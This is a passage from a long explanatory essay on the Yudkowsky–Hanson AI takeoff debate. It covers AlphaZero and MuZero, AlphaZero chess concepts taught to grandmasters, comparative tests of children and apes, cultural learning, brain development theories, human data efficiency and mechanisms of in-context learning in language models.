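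Within two months of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind removed some of its Go-specific assumptions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) applied a more general version, AlphaZero, to chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go. AlphaZero stopped using rotations and reflections of the board, which do not preserve the rules of chess, and allowed for draws by adding a result of 0. People still supplied the rules and a way to encode each game's board and moves.

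MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, learned its own substitute for the simulator. One part of its network turns what the program observes into an internal state. Another predicts the internal state and any reward that would follow an action, and a third predicts good moves and the eventual outcome. The search runs entirely on these predictions. MuZero matched AlphaZero at the board games and also learned dozens of Atari video games, for which it had no simulator to search with. It still received the list of actions available at each real turn and a score or result that defined success.

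DeepMind trained a new network for each game. The same machinery could learn Go or chess, but a network trained on Go learned nothing about chess, so only the machinery was general in these systems.

### Did the result favour Yudkowsky?

In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo Zero was evidence against Hanson's position, because it had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better as a result. As Yudkowsky read him, Hanson expected such accumulated knowledge and the need for components from many companies to prevent rapid gains. Instead, one laboratory had simplified its program and made it stronger. In two years, Go programs had gone from never seriously challenging a professional to playing far beyond professionals' reach, and none had redesigned itself. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not foreseen this speed either, and had lost money betting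 against it.

Hanson replied that he had never denied the power of simple tools on narrow tasks. Computers can sort lists and fit lines to data far better than people, using short general methods, and AlphaGo Zero had added another such method. He expected that a system able to do most of the work in the economy would need complex combinations of many tools, in which the details would matter more than the overall design. He thought one more tool was little evidence about that, and that the complexity of the most broadly capable systems would be a better guide.

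Hanson was right about the limits of the evidence. Go has exact rules and an undisputed winner, and a computer can play it millions of times without interacting with the outside world. Nobody has a comparable simulator for raising a child or running a company. Yudkowsky anticipated this objection and asked how much of the world had to be learned slowly, but AlphaGo Zero's results could not settle that question. When DeepMind took on StarCraft II, a video game with hidden information and a much larger choice of actions, it first trained its program to imitate human players.

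But the reply overlooks that the program improved when DeepMind removed the human games, the hand-made features, the second network and the separate method of playing out games quickly. If the program's power had come from its many details, removing them should have weakened it. At least in Go, much of the human contribution had become a hindrance. The computer scientist Richard Sutton later generalised this pattern in his essay *The Bitter Lesson*.

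The origins of the design fit Hanson's view better. Its network layout came from image recognition, its tree search came from Go programs of the 2000s, and its method of alternately judging a strategy and improving it came from mathematical work published in 1960. Hanson said in 2011 that most successes in AI come when computing gets cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously. AlphaGo Zero needed a good new combination of old ideas as well as the computing power, so it supports both men's views.

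### Language models and the two forecasts

Language models are the broader systems that Hanson had asked for, and they fit neither man's forecast completely. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, an essay written about fifteen years after the debate began, compares the two men's statements with what happened later. It judges that Yudkowsky was clearly right about Cyc, since Hanson had expected serious AI projects to import its hand-written knowledge and no leading system needed it. The essay also judges that Hanson was clearly right about computing power. Yudkowsky had guessed in 2008 that a human-level mind could run on a desktop computer of the time, but progress after 2012 depended on enormous increases in computing.

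The essay treats AlphaGo Zero as some evidence for Yudkowsky's view of how much human content matters, and GPT-4 as some evidence for Hanson's, because GPT-4 was trained on a large share of everything people have written. It concludes that the predictions were not "remotely clear enough for either person to claim reality as on their side", though it judges Hanson's record slightly better overall. One reader replied that Yudkowsky had the obvious advantage on how general AI designs would be and how soon advanced AI might arrive, and Hanson on the importance of computing and huge investment.

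The essay also credits Hanson with predicting that AI designs would converge and that systems would exchange what they had learned. Most leading models did become transformers, and engineers routinely reuse a network trained for one purpose in a system built for another. Several readers disputed the second prediction. It was still impractical to take a fact one language model had learned and insert it directly into another, and laboratories mostly trained new models from scratch.

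Language models fit neither forecast because they combine a fairly simple learner with a vast amount of human content. Hanson was right that a broadly capable system would need that content, but he expected it to arrive as many separately developed pieces, and in Cyc's case as statements typed by hand. Yudkowsky expected an AI to absorb human knowledge from the internet, but he thought its machinery would be so good that it would need less data than a person, and language models need vastly more. These models show that fairly simple machinery can acquire very broad content when it has enough text and computing power, but they don't show whether the machinery or the content matters more in general.

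### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero can also be used to examine Tintner's demand that an algorithm produce one new element. It trained without human games, so any concepts it has must come from the rules, its design and its own play. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched the network for chess concepts that people did not already have, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

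They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with a task and that one agent can pass to another. They represented each concept as a vector, a list of numbers describing a pattern of activity in one layer of the network. Multiplying each number in the vector by the matching number in the layer's activity and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present in a position.

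The researchers first collected positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, since the stronger version had presumably learned something that the weaker one had not. In each position they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search had chosen with inferior lines it had considered. They then looked for a vector that gave the chosen line a higher score at every step, or a lower one if the plan was to avoid something. Many vectors can do this, so they selected the one whose entries had the smallest total absolute value, which leaves most entries at zero and removes irrelevant detail.

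This produced many candidates, which had to pass two tests. The first was whether another program could learn the concept. The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on the others. To pass, it had to improve more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. When the program did learn a concept, 50 passes through a small set of examples improved it as much as 10,000 to 100,000 passes of self-play training would have, with the same learning machinery in both cases.

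The second test was for novelty. The researchers fed the network 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. In the layer they mainly studied, AlphaZero's positions produced activity that varied in 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the human positions. They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could always reconstruct it more accurately than the same number of patterns from human games, which removed another 27.1 per cent. The test is indirect because it compares games as AlphaZero's network represents them, and a player may understand an idea that seldom appears in human games.

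The grandmasters therefore provided the more direct evidence. Each first tried to find the best move in 12 or 16 puzzles, four per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines of play for the same puzzles, without any explanation in words. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Puzzles in each test | Correct before | Correct after |
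|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 12 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 12 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 16 | 38% | 44% |

Together the four players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it. All four improved, one of them by only one puzzle. No comparison group studied ordinary puzzles, so some of the gain may have come from practice or from easier puzzles in the final test. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty varied. They also found that players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then rejected it, perhaps because the players trusted familiar principles more.

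In an example of one concept, a grandmaster developed a bishop directly to a natural square, while AlphaZero first used it to attack a knight, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the same square. The advanced pawn left Black's king slightly weaker. In one continuation, this let White give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost. The grandmaster, who called the idea clever, had at first solved none of the four puzzles for this concept and later solved two of the four new ones.

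### A new element?

Provoking a pawn in this way and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas. Schut and colleagues found that AlphaZero's concepts often combined known ideas in ways that break the usual principles of good play. They suggest that people learn early which ideas belong in which positions, while AlphaZero started without those habits. In Boden's terms, this is combination and exploration. AlphaZero did not change the rules of chess or invent another game, so it would fail the standard of transformation that Tintner applied to music software.

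Tintner could also say that the rules supplied the options, since any beginner could make every move that AlphaZero makes. But chess players do not credit the rules of chess with a great player's ideas. A reader of the blog of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, answered a similar objection about new openings in Go. The reader called this kind of description uselessly reductionistic, because one could equally say that all human creativity recombines ways of contracting muscles.

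The concepts are a better candidate for a new element than the moves. AlphaZero started with random weights, and nobody programmed in the patterns that researchers later found in those weights or supplied games to copy the patterns from. The learning rule, the search and the layout of the network stayed the same throughout. The layout did fix the space of possible patterns in advance, since the layer in question always consists of 16,384 numbers. But Hosford's reply applies here too, because a brain also has a limited number of cells.

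A fixed algorithm therefore formed concepts that were useful and partly new to some of the best players in the world. This meets Tintner's demand by any standard that human chess players could also meet. It does not show that the algorithm could keep forming new concepts forever, because chess and Go are finite games under the rules these programs use. Perfect play therefore exists for each game, and a program that reached it would have no better moves to find.

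## Human beings and apes

Yudkowsky attributed the gap between people and chimpanzees to better learning machinery, and Hanson attributed it to accumulated culture. Both could be partly right, since a slightly better learner might be just good enough to start accumulating culture. They disagree about how much of the gap would remain if apes knew what people have learned, or if people knew none of it.

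### Two-year-olds and apes on the same tests

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested two explanations of human intelligence in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. The first is that bigger brains learn faster, remember more and reason better, which predicts that people will be ahead of apes at everything. The second, which they favoured, is that children have special skills for learning from other people and use them to learn everything else. This predicts that children who have not yet started school will beat apes at social tasks but not at physical ones.

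The team gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes lived in sanctuaries and a care centre in Africa and Indonesia. None of the participants had seen the tasks before, and the full set took each of them three to five hours. In the physical tasks they had to follow a reward as cups changed places, for example, or choose the larger of two amounts. In the social tasks they had to open a tube after watching someone do it, or work out what a person was trying and failing to reach. These are the average percentages of correct responses:

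| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causes and tools | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **Social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding others' goals and gaze | 65 | 40 | 36 |

The children and chimpanzees tied overall on the physical tasks, and the children scored about twice as high on the social ones. Some individual physical tasks showed large differences. Chimpanzees used a stick to rake in a reward on 74 per cent of trials, compared with 23 per cent for children. Children were better at judging from a rattling sound which cup held the reward, scoring 85 per cent to the chimpanzees' 61. Herrmann and colleagues therefore acknowledged that people may have a general ability to understand hidden causes, including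 other people's thoughts.

Much of the social gap comes from the three trials of learning from a demonstration. Without them, the children's social average would be about 69 per cent and the chimpanzees' about 49, so the gap would shrink from 38 points to 20. Those trials specifically measured copying, and the researchers later explained that children tend to copy the exact method they are shown, whereas apes often prefer to solve the problem their own way. Exact copying matters for culture because it preserves techniques that the learner does not understand.

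The physical scores are weak evidence that the two species have equal learning machinery. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so the children matched animals four times their age. The children had also been using language for about a year, so they had learned different things from the apes. The tests measured what each participant could already do, not how quickly it could learn something new.

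### Critics and later tests

In *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes* (2008), de Waal, Boesch and colleagues objected that the apes, unlike the children, had to take social cues from another species. The children also heard spoken instructions and had a parent beside them, while the apes were alone and confined. Herrmann and colleagues replied that most of these disadvantages should have lowered the apes' scores on the physical tests as well. The apes were also bolder with strangers than the children, and boldness did not predict scores on the social tests. The only earlier study to compare human and ape demonstrators had found no difference.

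That reply deals with shyness better than with the other differences, because spoken instructions could easily help more with a social task than with a physical one. *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* lists studies that reported a human advantage and finds that all of them tested the apes, but not the children, in cages. The apes and children also differed in age, preparation and testing procedure. Tomasello and Call (2008) answered similar criticism by pointing out that nobody had shown captive apes to be less capable than wild ones, and that apes raised by people seemed to be more capable.

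Researchers have since given some or all of the tests to ten other primate species and four species of parrot, according to *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*. Bonobos performed much like chimpanzees. More surprisingly, so did some animals with far smaller brains. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) tested 13 macaques and five baboons. Chimpanzees beat the macaques only at spatial tasks and tool use, and at none of the social tasks. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for a bird.

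Either brain size matters less than people had assumed, or the tests are poor at detecting differences between animals. Schmitt and colleagues suspected that the tests were at least partly the reason, because the original team had designed them to pick out human skills. Apes and monkeys both scored low on the social tests, so there may be real differences between them that the scores don't show. The human lead in copying and communication has held up, but the tests cannot rank species by the general power of their learning machinery.

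### Giving apes human contents

Raising an ape among people changes what it learns but not the learning machinery it inherits. *What's Special about Human Imitation* describes the boldest hypothesis about such apes, that a human upbringing makes their whole mental development more human-like.

A human upbringing helps apes. *Naïve, unenculturated chimpanzees fail to make and use flaked stone tools* cites an experiment in which human-raised chimpanzees were better than others at choosing a rake that would work. The apes that learned to strike sharp flakes from stones in early experiments had all lived closely with people and watched demonstrations. The paper reports that chimpanzees with neither advantage failed to make or use flaked tools. *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars* (2026) warns against treating the performance of traumatised or deprived apes as the limit of what apes can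 do.

Even the most successful human-raised apes have not caught up with people. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their infant son. Gua was better than the boy at many physical tasks but had not begun to speak when the experiment ended nine months later. Kanzi, a bonobo who grew up around people and used a keyboard of symbols, did much better at understanding language. In the late 1980s Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues gave him 660 unusual spoken requests, and he carried out 72 per cent correctly, compared with 66 per cent for a two-year-old girl. But Kanzi was eight, and he never went far beyond that level, as children soon do. He did not need a human voice to use his keyboard, so vocal anatomy does not explain the difference. Apes and children raised in similar ways developed different minds, which is good evidence that their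 learning machinery differs.

### What people lose without culture

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has collected the best-known evidence that general intelligence lies in what has been learned. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) he describes Robert Burke and William Wills, explorers who ran out of supplies in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people ate a fern called nardoo, which they prepared in steps that made it safe. The explorers skipped some of the steps, grew weaker despite eating plenty, and died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. Burke and Wills had human brains, but they could not work out in a few months what the local people had learned over many generations.

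Culture can also disappear while brains stay the same. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older and more knowledgeable members of an isolated Inuit group in north-west Greenland. The survivors could no longer make kayaks or bows, and nobody reinvented them. The group relearned these skills only in the 1860s, from other Inuit who arrived there.

Henrich published a simple model of this process in 2004. Each of *N* learners tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. The typical copy falls short by an amount *α*, but copies vary, with a spread *β*, and a few turn out better than the original. The average skill then changes in each generation by

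−*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*).

Skill grows only if group size *N* is greater than *e*^(*α*/*β* − 0.577). If *α* is seven times *β*, the group needs about 620 people. For a harder skill, with *α* nine times *β*, it needs about 4,550. Equally capable learners can therefore accumulate a skill in a large group and lose it in a small one. Researchers dispute how well the model fits history. In 2016, Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued that the archaeological record does not show population size driving the complexity of tools.

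Henrich's cases show that people depend on knowledge inherited from earlier generations, but not why only people have accumulated so much of it. MacLean (2016) separates the question of how culture has changed human thinking from the question of how humans became so cultural. One sign that children contribute something of their own comes from Nicaragua, where new schools began bringing deaf children together in the late 1970s. The children had no shared sign language to learn, so they started with gestures, which successive groups of young pupils turned into a language with its own grammar.

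Biologists have found differences between human and ape brains that might explain this. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, compared with an estimated six to nine billion in other great apes, and its connections take years longer to mature. Some of the differences affect learning directly. In 2021 Ewoud Schmidt and colleagues gave mice *SRGAP2C*, a gene that only humans have. Neurons in the mice's cortex received more connections from other neurons, and the mice became better at learning to tell sensations apart. But all these differences are modifications of a brain that humans and other apes largely share, and nobody has found a wholly new mechanism in humans.

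### Ruthenis and the tic-tac-toe player

Thane Ruthenis, an AI alignment researcher, thinks the human advantage over apes is a difference in kind. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (Ruthenis, 2023) argues that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, much as a programming language either can or cannot express every computable procedure. In the comments, Ruthenis wrote that general intelligence requires the ability to form any kind of concept and a planner that can use any such concept immediately, without trial and error.

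Ruthenis gave the example of someone who has forgotten tic-tac-toe and hears the rules again. With an hour to think, they could work out how to beat an opponent who moves at random. Imagining practice games would help, but Ruthenis thought the main step was to analyse the rules. The centre square lies on four of the eight winning lines, a corner on three and the middle of a side on two, so the centre looks like a good first move. An animal, by contrast, has to taste a new fruit, and learns what it is and whether it is good at the same time. On this view, an animal would gain little from inventing concepts in advance, because its planner could not use them. Ruthenis thought language models also lacked a planner that could.

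A reader who doubted that AI had any such threshold ahead of it replied by separating three things that might set people apart:

- Architecture: a general architecture needs little more than a memory and a way to control it, and many animals have both.
- Algorithm: animals also remember, pursue goals, try out strategies and plan with abstractions they have learned.
- Content: only people have language and culture, which let them pile up concepts and methods over generations.

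The reader concluded that learned content was enough to explain the gap between human beings and apes. Nobody can explain the rules of a game to an animal that has no language, so its failure to learn from rules is weak evidence about its planner. The reader added that programmers had long been able to combine general computers with general planning methods, including approximations of AIXI, but had gained much less from this than from other improvements.

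Ruthenis answered that language and culture depend on the general planner, because new abstractions are useless to a mind that cannot plan with them. The reader saw no need to add such a planner to the explanation. Ruthenis had also conceded that a general mind may take a long time to show what it can do, since people with modern brains lived as hunter-gatherers for thousands of years before they built civilizations. This makes the theory hard to test by looking at achievements. The two finally agreed that they would need experiments or a mathematical framework to make further progress.

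Some older experiments count against the idea that animals learn only through reward. In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik let rats wander through a maze for ten days with no food at the end. When they then put food there, the rats took only about a day to do as well as rats that had found food there all along. They had learned the layout before there was any food to find. In the 1960s a chimpanzee called Julia learned to choose between two keys by looking ahead through a series of transparent locked boxes, each holding the key to another. But rats may have evolved special machinery for finding their way, and Julia had long training with boxes.

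A decisive test would have to use rules unlike anything in the apes' evolutionary past and teach them without words. Human-raised apes could first explore, without reward, a device that follows arbitrary rules. The experimenter would then put food where the apes could reach it only by making a new sequence of several moves. If they found the sequence at the first attempt, on many unrelated devices, they would have the ability that Ruthenis thinks only people have. If they kept failing while people who had never acquired a language succeeded, learned content would not be enough to explain the gap between apes and people.

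### Does the brain start without knowledge?

Steven Byrnes, who thinks that finished minds must keep learning, has a theory of the brain that draws the line between machinery and contents in a different place. His *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* compares the genome to the code for training a neural network, a person's lifetime to the training, and the adult's way of thinking to the trained network. In his theory, the neocortex, the folded outer part of the brain, runs a learning algorithm that builds a model of the world and plans with it, while other parts of the brain calculate the rewards.

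In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), Byrnes estimated that about 96 per cent of the human brain by volume "learns from scratch", meaning that these parts produce nothing useful until they have learned something. In his account, the genome still specifies the learning algorithm, the wiring plan and the rewards, so the mind is not a blank slate. The remaining parts, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, have inborn reactions such as a fear of spiders.

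The size of the genome gives this view some support. Three billion base pairs at two bits each come to about 750 megabytes. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, and storing even one bit for each would take 12,500 gigabytes, or about 17,000 times as much. The genome is therefore too small to specify the strength of each connection separately. It could still produce a great deal of inborn structure from compact rules, just as a short program can draw an elaborate picture.

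Rewiring experiments provide more direct evidence. Mriganka Sur and colleagues redirected nerves from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally receives signals from the ears. The hearing cortex developed cells that responded to lines at particular angles, like those in the visual cortex, and the ferrets could use it to see. Some blind people who find their way by echoes use their visual cortex to process the sound. Much of what a region of the cortex does therefore seems to depend on its input.

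Critics point out that the rewired ferrets saw less sharply than normal ones, and that the same functions appear in roughly the same places in the brain in nearly everyone. Damage to one area can leave a person permanently unable to recognise faces, although one might expect a general learner to move the task elsewhere. Foals can stand and walk within hours of birth. Byrnes can attribute much early behaviour to the brainstem, and the consistent layout to inputs that always arrive in the same places.

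Studies of face recognition support both sides. Michael Arcaro and colleagues found in 2017 that monkeys raised without seeing faces did not develop the usual face-selective areas in the brain. But in 2020 Apurva Ratan Murty and colleagues reported that people blind from birth had a face-selective area in the usual place, and that it responded when they touched models of faces. Knowledge of faces seems to come from experience, but the genome influences where the brain stores it and probably which things are easy to learn.

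Byrnes's theory does not by itself explain why people outdo apes, because apes and other mammals also have a neocortex. He argues that a capable algorithm achieves little without a large enough brain, suitable rewards and a good environment. Culture was hard to start because early humans had no reason to share ideas if nobody listened, or to listen if nobody shared any. His view is therefore compatible with Hanson's explanation of human history, even though he expects AGI to come from better machinery. In *Foom & Doom 2* he attributes human abilities to "algorithmic tricks in human brains" that future AI systems will share.

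### Why people need so little data

If Byrnes is right about those tricks, people should need little data to learn. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel (2026) estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens, or word-sized pieces of text, by adulthood. Leading language models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while companies developing self-driving cars have used data from millions or billions of miles. Patel concludes that people learn fundamentally more efficiently.

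Other writers replied in 2026 that such comparisons mostly reflect earlier experience. A teenager who starts driving has already spent sixteen years learning about objects, movement and other people. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues showed how much new players of a video game rely on such knowledge. They disguised objects such as ladders, keys and monsters so that they were no longer recognizable. Players took less than two minutes to finish the original game but more than twenty to finish the disguised one. A learning program that had no such knowledge did about as well with most of the disguises as without them.

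Children also receive far more than words. The human retina sends the brain roughly ten million bits a second, according to a 2006 estimate by Kristin Koch and colleagues. Over twelve years of waking life, that is about 250 terabytes, three times as much as a text collection of 40 trillion tokens stored at two bytes each. Patel answers that people who are blind or deaf have the same general intelligence as everyone else, so the volume of sensory data cannot be what makes people clever. This is a strong reply to the claim that volume matters, but a weaker one to the claim that experience matters, because a blind child still spends years learning about objects and people by touch, sound and conversation.

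The brain's size might also help, since larger networks need less data. Patel argues that this effect is far too small. The formula that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted to language models in 2022 gives the prediction error as

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^0.34 + *B*/*D*^0.28,

where *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the amount of data, and *E*, *A* and *B* are constants. When a developer divides a computing budget in the best way between size and data, the *N* term is about 0.82 times the *D* term. An infinitely large network would reduce the *N* term to zero, so the *D* term could grow by a factor of 1.82 without increasing the error. The network would then need 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less data. Patel rounds this to ten, which is still far short of the factor of thousands to millions that he wants to explain.

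But the formula describes networks trained in the usual way. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen proposes in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that brains are enormous networks that learn in very large steps from small, varied and carefully filtered data. If so, both size and training method would matter, and we could learn little from the formula about their combined effect.

Some algorithms learn quickly in narrow settings. EfficientZero V2 (Wang and colleagues, 2024), a descendant of MuZero, learns a model of a video game and uses it to plan. After the equivalent of two hours' play, it beat the human benchmark in 15 of 26 Atari games. It did very badly at some games that require long exploration with few rewards, scoring 100 in *Private Eye* compared with about 70,000 for people. Knowing what keys and doors are for helps a great deal in such games, so some of the gap probably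 comes from what people have already learned.

Byrnes accepts that it is unfair to compare a teenager's hours of driving practice with all of a self-driving car's training. But he objects that no known general-purpose algorithm could learn to drive in 30 hours, even after the equivalent of eighteen years of exploring virtual worlds, reading and watching videos. If one existed, he argues, someone would have used it, because doing so would be much easier than what the car companies do. His opponents answer that a network large enough to learn this way might not fit in a car's computer, but concede that a few algorithmic ideas are still missing. Earlier experience therefore explains much of the human advantage in any one task, but the ability to turn a childhood's experience into useful knowledge still has to come from the learning machinery.

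## Language models that learn from their prompts

A language model acquires part of its learning machinery in training, whereas people inherit theirs. Engineers write the rule that adjusts the model's weights during training. The trained model can then learn from the text in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. Nobody programmed this second kind of learning, which emerged because it helps the model predict text. This is an example of meta-learning, in which one learning process produces another.

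In-context learning attracted wide attention in 2020, when Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI presented GPT-3. They told the model that a "Gigamuru", a made-up word, was a Japanese musical instrument, and asked it to use the word in a sentence. GPT-3 wrote about a Gigamuru that an uncle had given as a present. It could also pick up a task, such as unscrambling words, from a few worked examples. Larger models gained more from the examples than smaller ones.

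### Induction heads

A transformer's attention blocks carry information from one place in the text to another. Each block contains several attention heads. At every position, a head computes three lists of numbers, called the query, key and value, from what the network has stored there so far. It then scores the current position and each earlier one by multiplying the current query by that position's key, entry by entry, and adding the products. It turns each score *s* into a weight by dividing *e*^*s* by the sum of *e*^*s* over all the scored positions. It uses these weights to average the values, and adds the result to what the network has stored at the current position.

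In 2021 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic found that two heads in different layers can together continue a repeated pattern. Suppose the text so far is "zav rell moop zav". The first head copies into each position the token that came just before it. The second head then compares the current token, "zav", with those copies:

| Position | Token | Copy of the previous token | Score against "zav" |
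|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | zav | none | 0 |
| 2 | rell | zav | 5 |
| 3 | moop | rell | 0 |
| 4 | zav | moop | 0 |

With these scores, position 2 gets a weight of *e*⁵ / (*e*⁵ + 3), or 98 per cent. The value at that position encodes the token there, "rell", so the network predicts "rell" next. Researchers call the second head an induction head.

The two heads find where the current token occurred before and predict whatever followed it. Training stored this general rule in the weights, and it works even for tokens that never appeared together in the training text. The model holds the fact that "rell" follows "zav" only in its working state. Turing's answer about rules fits this case well, since the lasting rule in the weights produces short-lived rules in the working state.

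Catherine Olsson and colleagues (2022) measured how much better models predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This advantage appeared suddenly, early in training, just as induction heads formed. In small models, disabling the heads removed most of the advantage. For large models, the only evidence was that the two changes happened together.

Copying seems to matter less in larger models. Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with heads that extract the task from the examples, such as "give the opposite word". Across 12 models, disabling the task-extracting heads harmed learning from a few examples more than disabling the induction heads did, especially in larger models. Many of the task-extracting heads had begun as induction heads earlier in training, so the simpler mechanism may be a step towards the more abstract one.

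### Gradient descent inside an attention layer

Some tasks require a model to estimate a rule from examples. Suppose the prompt contains *N* pairs (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) and a new input *x*, and the model must predict the matching *y*. Linear regression predicts *Wx*, where *W* is a table of numbers that should make the error on the examples small:

*L*(*W*) = (1/2*N*) Σ ‖*Wx*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ‖²

One step of gradient descent from *W* = 0, with step size *η*, gives

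*W* = (*η*/*N*) Σ *y*ᵢ*x*ᵢᵀ

and the prediction for the new input is therefore

*Wx* = (*η*/*N*) Σ *y*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ · *x*).

Johannes von Oswald and colleagues (2023) pointed out that an attention head can compute exactly this sum. They used a simplified head that weights each value by its raw score instead of converting the scores with *e*^*s*. If the query is *x*, the keys are the *x*ᵢ and the values are (*η*/*N*)*y*ᵢ, the head's output is the prediction above.

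More layers can perform more steps. Each layer also subtracts its own prediction from the *y* stored with each example, which leaves the errors for the next layer to work on. Take the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), with *η*/*N* = 0.1 and a new input of 3. The true rule is *y* = 2*x*, so the answer should be 6:

| Layers | Implied *W* | Errors left on the examples | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 and 4 | 0 |
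| 1 | 1 | 1 and 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 and 1 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.25 and 0.5 | 5.25 |

The network's own weights don't change, and the *W* that improves from layer to layer exists only in the numbers the network computes from the prompt. Von Oswald and colleagues also used gradient descent to train small networks of this kind on many regression problems, and the trained networks behaved almost exactly like the hand-made construction.

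Real language models are less tidy. Lingfeng Shen, Aayush Mishra and Daniel Khashabi objected in 2023 that the order of the examples affects a language model's answers, whereas it makes no difference to the sum above. Benoit Dherin and colleagues at Google (2025) derived a looser result that applies to ordinary transformer blocks. Let *a* be the attention output for the current token without the context, *a* + *δ* the output with it, and *W* the weights of the next layer. Then

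*W*(*a* + *δ*) = (*W* + (*Wδ*)*a*ᵀ / ‖*a*‖²) *a*.

The context therefore has the same effect as a temporary change to the weights. This makes working state harder to distinguish from stored contents, but it is little evidence of how well a model learns, because the equation is an identity that also holds when the context is misleading.

### Which training data produce the ability

Stephanie Chan and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) trained transformers to label handwritten characters and varied how often each character appeared. The networks learned from their context when the data came in bursts, with the same character several times in one sequence, and when there were many rare characters. They memorised the labels in their weights instead when the data was evenly spread. Ordinary text is also bursty. A surname may be rare in the language as a whole but occur twenty times in one article,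 so a network that can learn it from the article predicts the text better.

More varied training problems can also lead a transformer to learn a general method instead of a fixed set of answers. Allan Raventós and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on regression problems, each with its own hidden rule. Networks trained on up to about 16,000 rules treated every new problem as if it must have one of those rules. Somewhere between 16,000 and 33,000 rules, the networks began to solve unfamiliar problems almost as well as the best method for arbitrary linear rules.

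But the procedure may cover only the kinds of problem in the training data. Steve Yadlowsky and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) trained a transformer on straight lines and sine waves. From a few points in the prompt, it could identify the kind of function and continue it, but its predictions could break down when the function was a mixture of the two. Further training can also remove the ability. In 2023 Aaditya Singh and colleagues found that some small networks acquired in-context learning, then came to rely on associations in their weights instead.

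### How far it reaches

Models sometimes use a fact better when it is in the prompt than when it is in their weights. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues (2025) gave models invented facts, either through further training or in the prompt. After training on the facts, models often failed to reverse a relation or draw a simple logical conclusion from two statements. They usually succeeded when the facts were in the prompt.

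Language models have more trouble learning from explanations than from examples. In 2024 Google reported that its Gemini 1.5 Pro model could translate Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, about as well as a person when both had the same grammar book and other materials to learn from. Seth Aycock and colleagues (2025) then tested the parts of the grammar book separately. Almost all the benefit came from its translated example sentences rather than its explanations of the grammar.

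A model can also form a new structure from its prompt and fail to use it. Core Francisco Park and colleagues (2025) assigned everyday words to the points of a hidden grid and gave a model a long sequence of those words, produced by a random walk between neighbouring points. As the prompt grew, the model's internal representations of the words came to match the grid. Michael Lepori and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could use such structures in simple tasks. Open models struggled even when their internal representations contained the structure, and the best commercial models tested were unreliable.

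Larger tests from the same period gave similar results. For the CL-bench test of early 2026, experts wrote 500 documents containing rules, procedures and facts that could not have been in the models' training data. Ten leading models completed 17 per cent of the tasks on average, and the best of them, GPT-5.1, completed 24 per cent. Adrian de Wynter (2025) concluded from a large set of experiments that in-context learning is real learning but generalises poorly, because accuracy varied widely between tasks that were formally alike. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these scores are out of date. The models in these studies had difficulty absorbing an unfamiliar system of rules and then reasoning with it, an ability closer to what Tintner and Ruthenis had in mind than copying patterns.

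### Slots and modules

*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* gives an example of what Ruthenis thought language models were doing in 2023. A model is told that "vulpnftj" equals −1 and asked for 3 + vulpnftj. It answers 2, although it has almost certainly never seen that variable name. Ruthenis supposed that the network already contained something like a mathematics engine, with a list of variables and slots for each one's name and value, before it was given the new name.

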